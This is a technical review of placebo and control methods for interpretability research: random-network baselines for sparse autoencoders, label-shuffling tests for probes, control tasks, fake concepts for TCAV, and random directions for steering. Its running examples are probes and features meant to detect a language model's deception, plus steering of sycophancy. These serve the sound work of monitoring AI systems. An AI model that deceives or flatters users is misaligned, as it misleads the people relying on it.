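A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random networks. It was also high in the control, whose features had no consistent meaning, so entropy is not a sufficient test by itself. The trained model differed from the control in having a group of features with both high entropy and accurate descriptions.

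Another test is whether the same features come back when researchers retrain the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (identical directions score 1, and directions at right angles score 0). About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The share of stable features fell sharply on a GPT-2 with random weights, although the automatic descriptions could still score well.

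Reappearance is a useful check, but it can mislead in both directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs span much the same part of the activation space, so an SAE may be dividing up real structure differently each time. Meaningless features can also reappear. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applies SAEs to a network that classifies the debris of particle collisions. On a random copy of the network, the SAEs left 0.6% to 3.7% of the variance unexplained, which was comparable to or better than on the trained network. At most 4.8% of their features reappeared on the random copy, but up to 32% did on shuffled activations.

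Two other measures concern structure instead of readability. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how many features going into a part of the network influence each feature coming out of it. These connections were always substantially sparser in trained networks than in re-randomized ones, both for ordinary SAEs and for a version designed to make the connections sparse. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measures how much features interfere with one another when they are read out linearly. For SAEs from a random network, interference was within 0.7% of the theoretical minimum in all ten layers tested, and for SAEs from the trained network it was further from the minimum. However, the ten layers came from a single random network, so they are closer to one random draw than to ten.

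These measures are better than an average interpretability score for deciding whether an SAE reflects training at all, but none of them can show that a feature is correctly labeled "deception". Other products of training could also make features more stable or connections sparser.

### Artificial data with known features

The random-network tests don't show whether an SAE finds the right features in a trained network. Nobody knows what the right features of a language model are, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* begins with artificial data. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity to some SAE feature was above 0.8. The best match in a dictionary of 3,200 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.35.

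An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, three of the four SAE designs explained around 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, two of the designs still explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

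The exception was TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every token and recovered far more of the true features. On another synthetic benchmark, where features are correlated, its average best match was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three designs at the same sparsity setting. TopK serves as a positive control because it shows that at least some of the features could be recovered.

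The paper argues that TopK's success is an artifact of the simplified data, since partly frozen TopK SAEs also score nearly as well as trained ones on a real language model. This doesn't follow, because if the usual scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions and adds them up to rebuild the activations. In its tests on real models, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares fully trained SAEs with three baselines. The first has a decoder frozen at random directions. The second has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The third has a frozen encoder, so training adjusts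 only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature becomes active.

The researchers trained all of these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, both open language models. Besides reconstruction and interpretability, they measured probing and editing. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the single feature most associated with a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts alone. For example, they might copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

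The table gives averages over three runs for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs on probing, editing and interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). But it takes the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline came that close on all three. Its 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did poorly at editing, and its 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing.

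Across both models and two SAE designs, the trained SAE did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so it is also too strong to say that the baselines "match" it. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE beat the best baseline at probing by 0.05 with one design and 0.08 with the other.

The difference in probing scores between the trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder is not statistically significant, but three runs of each are too few to show that they are equal. The reported standard deviations give a 90% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.07 for the trained SAE's advantage. Probing scores are noisy even when the SAE stays the same. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE from the same layer of Gemma five times with different random seeds, and calculated that a difference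 between two single runs must be at least 0.035 to be reliable. Still, the SAE with the frozen decoder came close to the trained one, scoring 0.19 above guessing compared with 0.22.

The editing results provide a real comparison only on layer 12 of Gemma. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve the other facts but fail to alter the intended one. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it still scored 0.485 on editing. In those two settings the test could barely distinguish a good SAE from a useless one, so the close scores mean little.

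### What a soft-frozen decoder can learn

On that layer, the baseline that matched the trained SAE was the soft-frozen decoder, and it may not be a proper placebo. The no-effect assumption requires that the baseline can't learn the features. A limit of 0.8 sounds strict, but a direction d of length 1 that has moved that far from its starting point r is

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u can be any direction of length 1 at right angles to r. Training can choose u to point toward a real feature, which gives d a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best match among all 73,728 random starting directions would typically be only about 0.09.

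*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* defends the baseline by calculating that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The calculation rules out an exact match but not the partial match of 0.6.

Its experiment with tighter limits is more informative, and shows that the objection is right about editing. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the free part of each direction from 0.6 to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. With a completely frozen decoder that had the same kind of random start, the score fell to 0.56. An edit with no effect would score 0.5, so the tightly limited decoder kept most of the trained SAE's advantage over that baseline, while the frozen one kept about a quarter. A small amount of movement was therefore enough to learn most of what the editing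 test measures.

The objection fails for probing, where the completely frozen decoder did at least as well as the soft-frozen one. But probing and interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder computes, and both of these baselines still trained the encoder. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter placebo for these two scores, and it did worse. Its probing score was 0.64, significantly below the trained SAE's 0.72, and only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

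The frozen decoder is still a good test of a narrower inference. Researchers often find that a feature is active on texts about a concept, then treat its decoder direction as the model's own direction for that concept. In a frozen decoder the direction is random, yet the feature can predict the concept nearly as well as one with a trained decoder. A good label is therefore no evidence that adding the feature's direction to the activations will produce the labeled behavior.

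### Average scores and individual features

Both placebos show that a high average score does not prove that an SAE has found a network's real features. Other scores can also mislead. Chanin tested a widely used set of SAE benchmarks and found that, at some settings, two of them gave worse scores the longer an SAE trained, which taken at face value would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

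Neither placebo shows that SAEs find nothing real. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. An average over 100 or 200 sampled features is also weak evidence about any single feature outside the sample. A feature that tracks deception could exist in a dictionary made up mostly of word detectors, or be missing from one with excellent scores.

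A claim about a particular feature therefore needs its own test. The Anthropic researchers ran several tests in 2023 on a feature for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That alone would be weak evidence that the network had learned anything, because the script is visible in the tokens and a random network might have such a feature too. But when the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE was trained only on activations, not on how the rest of the network used them, so this effect is evidence about the network. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity correlated with that of the first feature at 0.91.

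A deception feature is harder to test, because the letters in a text don't show whether it is deceptive. If a team picks the best of 73,728 features, it should run the same search on SAEs from random networks and on SAEs with frozen encoders, then compare the best feature from each on new conversations. The same applies when a system card, the safety document an AI company publishes with a new model, reports that a feature drives misconduct.

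## Shuffling the labels

Researchers can also test a probe without random networks by keeping the trained network and its activations, reassigning the labels at random, and retraining only the probe. (The shuffled-label test for saliency maps retrains the whole network.) Passing the probe test supports only the weakest claim about a probe, that the information is present in the activations.

### The procedure for a probe

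Suppose a team has 40 conversations on different topics and picked 20 of them at random to begin with an instruction to deceive. The test has five steps:

1. Record the activations once, at every layer the team might use.
2. Run the full analysis with the real labels. This means choosing the layer and the regularization, training the probe, and computing its AUROC on held-out conversations.
3. Shuffle the 40 labels among the conversations.
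4. Run the full analysis again with the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer and regularization.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count the shuffles whose AUROC is at least as high as the real one.

Say the real AUROC is 0.74 and 3 of 999 shuffles reach it. Then

p = (1 + 3) / (999 + 1) = 0.004.

A single shuffle that scores near 0.5 is much weaker evidence. With 40 conversations, the shuffled AUROCs have a standard deviation of roughly 0.09, so about one shuffle in seven scores above 0.60 by chance.

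The team could save time by keeping the original probe and shuffling only the held-out labels. This is valid if the held-out conversations weren't used to train or choose the probe. In cross-validation, however, every conversation is used to train probes that score other conversations, so the team has to retrain after each shuffle. Braun tested a similar shortcut in simulations of models that had memorized no benchmark questions. Resampling the questions without retraining the probe gave false alarms up to 8.7% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. Shuffling the labels and retraining gave false alarms 2.0% to 2.5% of the time.

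### Labels that belong to scenarios

A common mistake is to shuffle individual responses when the labels belong to larger units. Suppose the team writes ten scenarios, instructs the model to deceive in five of them, and samples 100 responses to each. The team has 1,000 labeled responses but assigned only ten labels. There are 252 ways to choose five scenarios out of ten, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004, however many responses the team collects. This minimum doubles if the team retrains the probe for each shuffle, because swapping every label reverses the probe's scores and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

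Shuffling the labels of the 1,000 responses one by one treats the responses as independent, but responses to the same scenario share a topic, characters and wording. If a probe trained on other data gives all the responses in a scenario about the same score, its AUROC effectively compares five scores with five others. An AUROC of 0.76 is 14 standard deviations above 0.5 under single-response shuffling. But when whole scenarios are shuffled, 28 of the 252 possible assignments give an AUROC at least that high, so p = 0.11.

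Cross-validation can inflate a probe's AUROC if responses to the same scenario appear in both the training and the held-out data. The probe can then predict labels from features that identify the scenario, and its AUROC may be close to 1 even if the activations contain nothing about deception. Shuffling the labels of single responses doesn't reveal the problem, because it mixes the labels within each scenario, so identifying the scenario no longer helps to predict them. Shuffling labels by whole scenario does reveal it, because the probe can learn the new labels just as well and the AUROC stays close to 1. The team should therefore keep scenarios whole both when it splits the data and when it shuffles the labels.

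The team would need more scenarios, since adding responses to the same scenarios won't help. Twenty scenarios, ten of each kind, allow 184,756 assignments. The team could also write an honest and a deceptive version of every scenario, then shuffle by randomly choosing whether to swap the two labels within each pair. Ten such pairs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments.

*Same Evidence, Different Target* is a good example to follow. The researchers trained probes on 144 prompts, eight for each of 18 scenarios. Each prompt gives a result from an empirical study and a causal claim. The label records whether the result favors the claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved, or concerns a different question.

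For each shuffle, the researchers drew a random relabeling rule for every scenario and applied it to all eight of its prompts. In one scenario, every "favors" might become "unresolved" and every "unresolved" might become "challenges". Prompts within a scenario that had shared a label still did, but a label no longer meant the same thing across scenarios. The researchers then retrained the probe and scored it on an unchanged test set. They did this 1,000 times for each of three language models. No shuffle matched the real result, so each p-value was 1/1,001.

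The test set consisted of 49 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contained identical evidence but asked different questions, so they needed different labels. A probe that detected only whether the evidence sounded favorable could never label both correctly. The real probes labeled both correctly in 18 to 21 pairs.

For the main tests, the researchers fixed the layer and the regularization in advance, so they had no choices to repeat in each shuffle. Such choices can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the labels) rose from 0.658 to 0.774 when the researchers used cross-validation to choose the regularization. They claim only that a linear probe can recover the label, not that the models use this information when they answer.

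### Control tasks and selectivity

An ordinary shuffle leaves nothing for a probe to learn, so even a very powerful probe falls to chance on new data. The shuffle therefore can't show how much of the real score the probe could have achieved by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a baseline for this.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as one of 45 types, such as a singular noun. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. This is in effect a grouped shuffle with words as the groups.

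Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested linear probes and multilayer probes (small neural networks) on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
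| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large multilayer probes learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Their high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar in a convenient form. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced memorization and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular form of regularization, didn't reliably reduce memorization.

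Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes each word's identity easier to read.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have scored well by memorizing, but not that it did. Researchers still use the measure. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, gives every distinct word in a multilingual dataset a random part of speech in the same way. A team with a lie probe could assign each city in its questions a random label and check how well a probe learns those labels. If it learns them almost perfectly, the team should test the lie probe only on cities it was not trained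 on.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that selectivity favors the wrong probes. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the labels T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe's expected loss on new data is never below H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing. Pimentel and colleagues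 see no reason to penalize memorization, because learning a language involves a lot of it.

In place of random labels, they propose a control function c, which deliberately removes some information from the activations. Theirs replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, so that the context is lost. They call the difference the gain:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

For English parts of speech, the label entropy H(T) was 3.61 bits. About 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained with the fixed word vectors and 0.23 with the activations of a multilingual BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). BERT did better than the word vectors in only five of the eleven languages tested. These results agree with those from random networks, where most of a probe's apparent success also came from the words themselves.

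Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their argument. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so the activations contain as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about the network. The same is true of most networks with random weights. To find out what training achieved, researchers need to measure how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues call for better ways to do so.

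Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed one a few weeks earlier. They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the simplest version, the sender transmits a small first batch without any compression. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to compress the next batch, and so on. If there are K possible labels and the first batch has t of them, the total is

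t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next batch | activations, earlier labels).

A simple pattern gives a short code because the probe learns it from the first few batches. Random tags take many more bits, since the probe can't predict a word's tag until it has seen that word.

On ELMo's first layer, a large multilayer probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones. The code lengths were much further apart, at 96,000 and 515,000 bits. On ELMo's input layer, which represents words without their context, the same probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The real tags still had the shorter code (173,000 bits against 302,000). Voita and Titov also found that code length changed little with the size of the probe, so researchers don't have to search for a size that gives a clear result.

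Accuracy on a control task depends on how clearly the activations identify each word, as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe itself can learn random tags, but in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers gave the language model random weights. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same activations, and harder to interpret when the activations differ.

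### Medical questions and brain recordings

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to detect whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct. They used 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. Across four small language models, they report AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 with the real labels and an average of 0.488 with shuffled ones.

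The two figures are not directly comparable because the real AUROCs come from the best layer for each model and style, while 0.488 is an average over all layers. With shuffled labels, the best layers had average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.58, depending on the style, and the highest single value was 0.62. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores therefore raised the average AUROC to about 0.04 to 0.08 above the 0.5 expected by chance. The real probes still did clearly better, but Mishra and colleagues give no p-value.

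Zare's tests of models pretrained on brain recordings include p-values, each computed from 100 shuffles. A patient's diagnosis applies to the whole recording, so Zare shuffled diagnoses between participants instead of between the four-second segments of their recordings. For seizure detection, where every patient contributes segments with and without seizures, Zare shuffled the labels within each patient. The table gives the results for one of the models, REVE.

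| Task | Real AUROC | Shuffled AUROC (mean ± standard deviation) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 0.860 | 0.507 ± 0.114 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.099 |

The comparison between the two dementias, one of the benchmark's most promising results, fails the test because nine of the 100 shuffles scored at least as high as the real labels' 0.670. The test used one average per participant, while the headline AUROC of 0.767 comes from scoring segments, so the test doesn't apply directly to that figure.

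The failure is also weak evidence that the recordings contain no such information. The study had only 59 participants, and the shuffled scores varied so much that the probe would have needed an AUROC of roughly 0.69 to pass at the 5% level. Another pretrained model, BIOT, reached 0.687 on the same task when Zare scored segments, and passed with p = 0.02.

The seizure result has the opposite problem. Neighboring segments of a recording resemble each other, and a seizure usually covers several in a row, so shuffling them one at a time probably makes the spread of 0.010 too small, just as shuffling single responses does. But even if the true spread were ten times as wide, the real AUROC would be almost three standard deviations above the shuffled average.

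### Why a confound passes the test

Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else in the data, including things the researchers never meant to measure. Suppose a model has no internal signal for lying, and a team trains a probe on 100 deceptive and 100 honest conversations. The script that generated the conversations ended every deceptive prompt with a colon and every honest one with a period. The probe learns to detect the punctuation, and its AUROC is 1.00.

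The team shuffles the labels 999 times. In a typical shuffle, roughly 46 to 54 of the 100 prompts with a colon get the label "lie", so punctuation barely predicts the label and the AUROC falls to about 0.5. No shuffle comes near 1.00, so p = 0.001. The test has worked correctly, because the activations do contain information that separates the two sets of conversations, but that information is about punctuation. A probe meant to track the truth would also pass if it tracked the answer a task prescribes.

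In Zare's study, probes identified which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000, and shuffling the labels reduced this to about 0.5. The datasets differ in country, equipment and patients, among other things. If most of the patients with a disease came from one dataset and most of the healthy people from the other, a probe could "diagnose" the disease by recognizing the dataset, and it would easily pass the shuffle test. In Braun's simulations, the suspect and comparison questions differed only in their text, yet a test based on the probe's raw accuracy indicated memorization every time.

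The medical probes had a milder version of the problem. The language model that rewrote the answers tended to make the correct ones longer, and a classifier given only the word count reached AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.77. To check whether the probes relied on length, Mishra and colleagues trained new ones on the original exam answers, where word count barely predicted correctness (0.52). These averaged 0.653, compared with 0.775 on the textbook-style rewrites. They conclude that the signal is not an artifact of length. The 0.653 supports this, but length may explain part of the drop from 0.775.

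If the team knows about a confound, it can shuffle the labels only among cases that match on it. Suppose 80 of the 100 deceptive prompts and 20 of the 100 honest ones end with a colon, and the rest end with a period. Punctuation alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, which would easily pass an ordinary shuffle test. The team can instead shuffle the labels separately within the colon prompts and within the period prompts. Each shuffle keeps 80 deceptive prompts with a colon, so a probe that uses only punctuation also scores about 0.80 on the shuffled labels and fails the test. To pass, a probe must separate deceptive from honest prompts that have the same punctuation.

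Shuffling within groups works only for confounds that the team has thought of and recorded, and that don't match the labels perfectly. In the original example, every prompt with a colon was deceptive, so shuffling within each group changes nothing and the p-value is 1. No analysis of those 200 conversations can separate lying from punctuation, so the team has to collect new ones in which both kinds of prompt end the same way.

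## Using fake concepts and random directions

Shuffling the labels can't show that a probe tracks lying rather than punctuation, or that the network uses the information the probe detects. To test these claims, researchers can keep the same trained network and apply a placebo treatment, either by using a fake concept or by pushing the activations in another direction.

### Concept activation vectors

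*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of this kind. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras. They collect a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, record the image classifier's activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The linear classifier's coefficients give a direction from the random pictures toward the striped ones, called a concept activation vector (CAV).

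The sensitivity of one zebra photo x to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v,

where v is the CAV and ∇h(x) is the gradient of the network's zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. It is positive if a small step toward stripes would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photos with a positive sensitivity.

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same striped pictures but a new random set each time. They accept the concept if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless concept.

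A fake concept can easily pass this test. Suppose a researcher picks 50 random pictures, calls them a concept, and compares them with 500 new random sets of 50. The same 50 pictures are used in every run, so their chance peculiarities push all 500 CAVs the same way. The effect is largest in a layer after which the network is linear, because the gradient there is the same for every photo and each run gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1.

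If the CAV is the difference between the two sets' average activations, the score is 1 when the fake concept's average lies further along the gradient than the random set's, and 0 otherwise. A fake concept one standard deviation above the mean lies further along than 84% of random sets, so its TCAV score averages 0.84. Across many fake concepts, these averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with 500 runs each, about 90% of the concepts would have averages significantly different from 0.5. In other layers the scores are less extreme, but the runs still share the same concept pictures.

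The 500 runs measure how stable the score is for one set of pictures, but the researcher needs to know how often a set with no concept in it would score as high. A better test is to make 99 fake concepts from random pictures, average each one's score over its own runs, and rank the striped concept's average against theirs.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study the variation in TCAV scores that comes from the choice of random pictures, which can give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows, because the score depends only on the sign of each photo's sensitivity, and sensitivities near zero keep switching sign. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend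 averaging many runs with modest random sets. Averaging makes the score more stable for both real and fake concepts, so stability alone does not show that a concept is real.

A CAV can also be entangled with another concept, as Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability*. They trained a network on pictures of colored shapes in which only triangles were ever red. Red had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though color doesn't define that class and the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles. The examples of red were all triangles, so the CAV for red pointed partly toward triangles. Random pictures can't reveal this because they contain no excess of triangles. A better comparison would use red squares and circles, although the network has never seen any.

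Nicolson and colleagues found a less obvious case in a network that detects melanoma. The classifiers used to produce CAVs for medical features, such as irregular blood vessels, were only 50% to 65% accurate. The resulting TCAV scores still agreed across layers and matched what a doctor would expect. Using images without the feature as the comparison set raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the CAVs for opposite features, such as regular and irregular vessels, then tended to resemble each other. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful.

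Long lists of concepts add a selection problem. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a simple linear model in which only one concept matters. The chance that a standard method ranks that concept first falls exponentially with the number of irrelevant concepts on the list. Researchers who report the top concept out of 200 should therefore compare it with the top concept out of 200 fake ones.

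### Four placebo directions for steering

A steering vector changes the activations more, and researchers observe the model's behavior instead of a gradient. If a vector for honesty makes a model more truthful, they need to know whether other vectors would have done the same. The table lists four placebos, roughly from easiest to hardest to outperform.

| Placebo direction | How to make it | What a real vector rules out by beating it |
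|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | Draw from all directions with equal probability | Any push of this length would do |
| Covariance-matched | Subtract two random draws that have the same averages and correlations as real activations | Any push along the lines where activations normally vary would do |
| Random SAE feature | Pick a feature from the dictionary without looking at its label | Any feature in the dictionary would do |
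| Same recipe, unrelated pairs | Average the activation differences over sentence pairs with another contrast, such as formal and casual wording | Any consistent contrast between texts would do |

Uniformly random directions are a weak placebo because they are nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between a random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/d and the typical cosine is 1/√d. Three of the four models in Raj (2026), *How Far Can You Steer?*, have 4,096 activations per token, so the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. A random push of length 10 moves the activations only about 0.16 along the honesty direction. Drawing more directions barely helps, since the largest cosine among 999 of them would typically be about 0.05.

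If random directions are drawn to match the activations' covariance, their typical cosine with the target direction is roughly the square root of the target's share of the variance. If the honesty direction accounts for 2% of the variance, the typical cosine is about 0.14, nine times as large as for uniformly random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured how much pushing the model's activations in different directions changed its next-token predictions. Covariance-matched directions and the features of every SAE they tested had larger effects than uniformly random directions. Features from sparser SAEs had larger effects, and only some SAEs had features with larger effects than the covariance-matched directions, so the order of the middle two rows of the table can depend on the SAE.

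The choice of placebo changed a conclusion about the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers had called these errors pathological because replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction altered the model's predictions far more than a uniformly random change of the same size. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used random changes that matched the covariance of GPT-2's activations, the difference in effect was generally much smaller, though the result varied by layer.

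Lee and Heimersheim also tried the difference between two real activations, which is like the table's last placebo with a single pair of sentences. This difference had about the same effect as a covariance-matched direction. Averaging over many pairs should make a placebo that is harder to beat, because the average keeps the contrast the pairs share, which the model may have learned to act on. Lee and Heimersheim didn't test this, since they measured the overall change in predictions and not any particular behavior.

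Many claims that a vector has a specific effect are tested only against random vectors, the weakest placebo. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that a vector for analogies raised one of the scores for Gemma-2-9B's answers from about 3.2 to 3.9, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged, and concludes that the effect is "not a generic perturbation artifact". The comparison rules out the vector's length as the cause, but the vector might instead represent vivid or detailed writing, which might also produce more analogies. A vector made from sentence pairs that contrast vivid with plain descriptions would be a better placebo.

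### Matching the placebo to the real vector

Researchers can easily give a placebo the same length as the real vector and apply it at the same layer and tokens. Matching the damage to the model's general ability is harder, because vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. To match it, Raj rescaled random directions until their effect on the model's predictions for unrelated prompts was within 10% of the real vector's.

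Raj tested 109 steering settings, covering seven behaviors such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each setting's real vector was compared with 20 random directions of equal length, 20 damage-matched random directions, and 20 vectors built the same way as the real one, but with each sentence pair reversed with probability one half. The real vectors shifted the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. The average shift was close to zero for all three types of placebo.

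Those averages can understate the placebo effects. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so their effects largely cancel in the average even if each one is large. A better comparison ranks the real vector among the individual placebos at the same setting. With K placebo directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), or 0.048 for Raj's 20. A Bonferroni correction for all 109 settings would require 2,179 directions per setting, so Raj treats the ranking as descriptive evidence.

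A placebo matched on one kind of damage can still do too little or too much of another. Raj chose settings meant to lower scores by at most 3 points on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but those settings lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems by about 10 points on average. Researchers can avoid relying on a single match by varying the strength of every vector and plotting the change in behavior against several measures of damage.

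The placebo also needs the same tuning as the real vector. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) searched for the best layer, strength and position for both real and random vectors. On math problems in 12 languages, the real vectors scored 65.87 and the random ones 62.43. The paper notes that such a search can partly adapt even a random direction to the task.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the steering strength to each context. Random directions rarely steered the model at a fixed strength, but with context-dependent strengths they did about as well as learned directions on several tasks. Success on those tasks is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents the intended concept, because the choice of strengths may account for most of the effect.

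Filtering only the real directions can also bias the comparison in their favor. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of AI personas, found that 69% to 85% of random directions had no distinct effect, depending on the layer, compared with 21% to 26% of SAE features. But the features had already passed several filters that weren't applied to the random directions. The filters may explain some of the gap, and testing a sample of unfiltered features would show how much.

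### When the placebo has an effect

Random directions often change a model's behavior. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the share of outputs in the target category by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), random pushes made some Qwen models drift from Chinese into English. Random directions are still valid placebos, because they are meant to measure the effect of a generic disturbance, which the real vector has to exceed.

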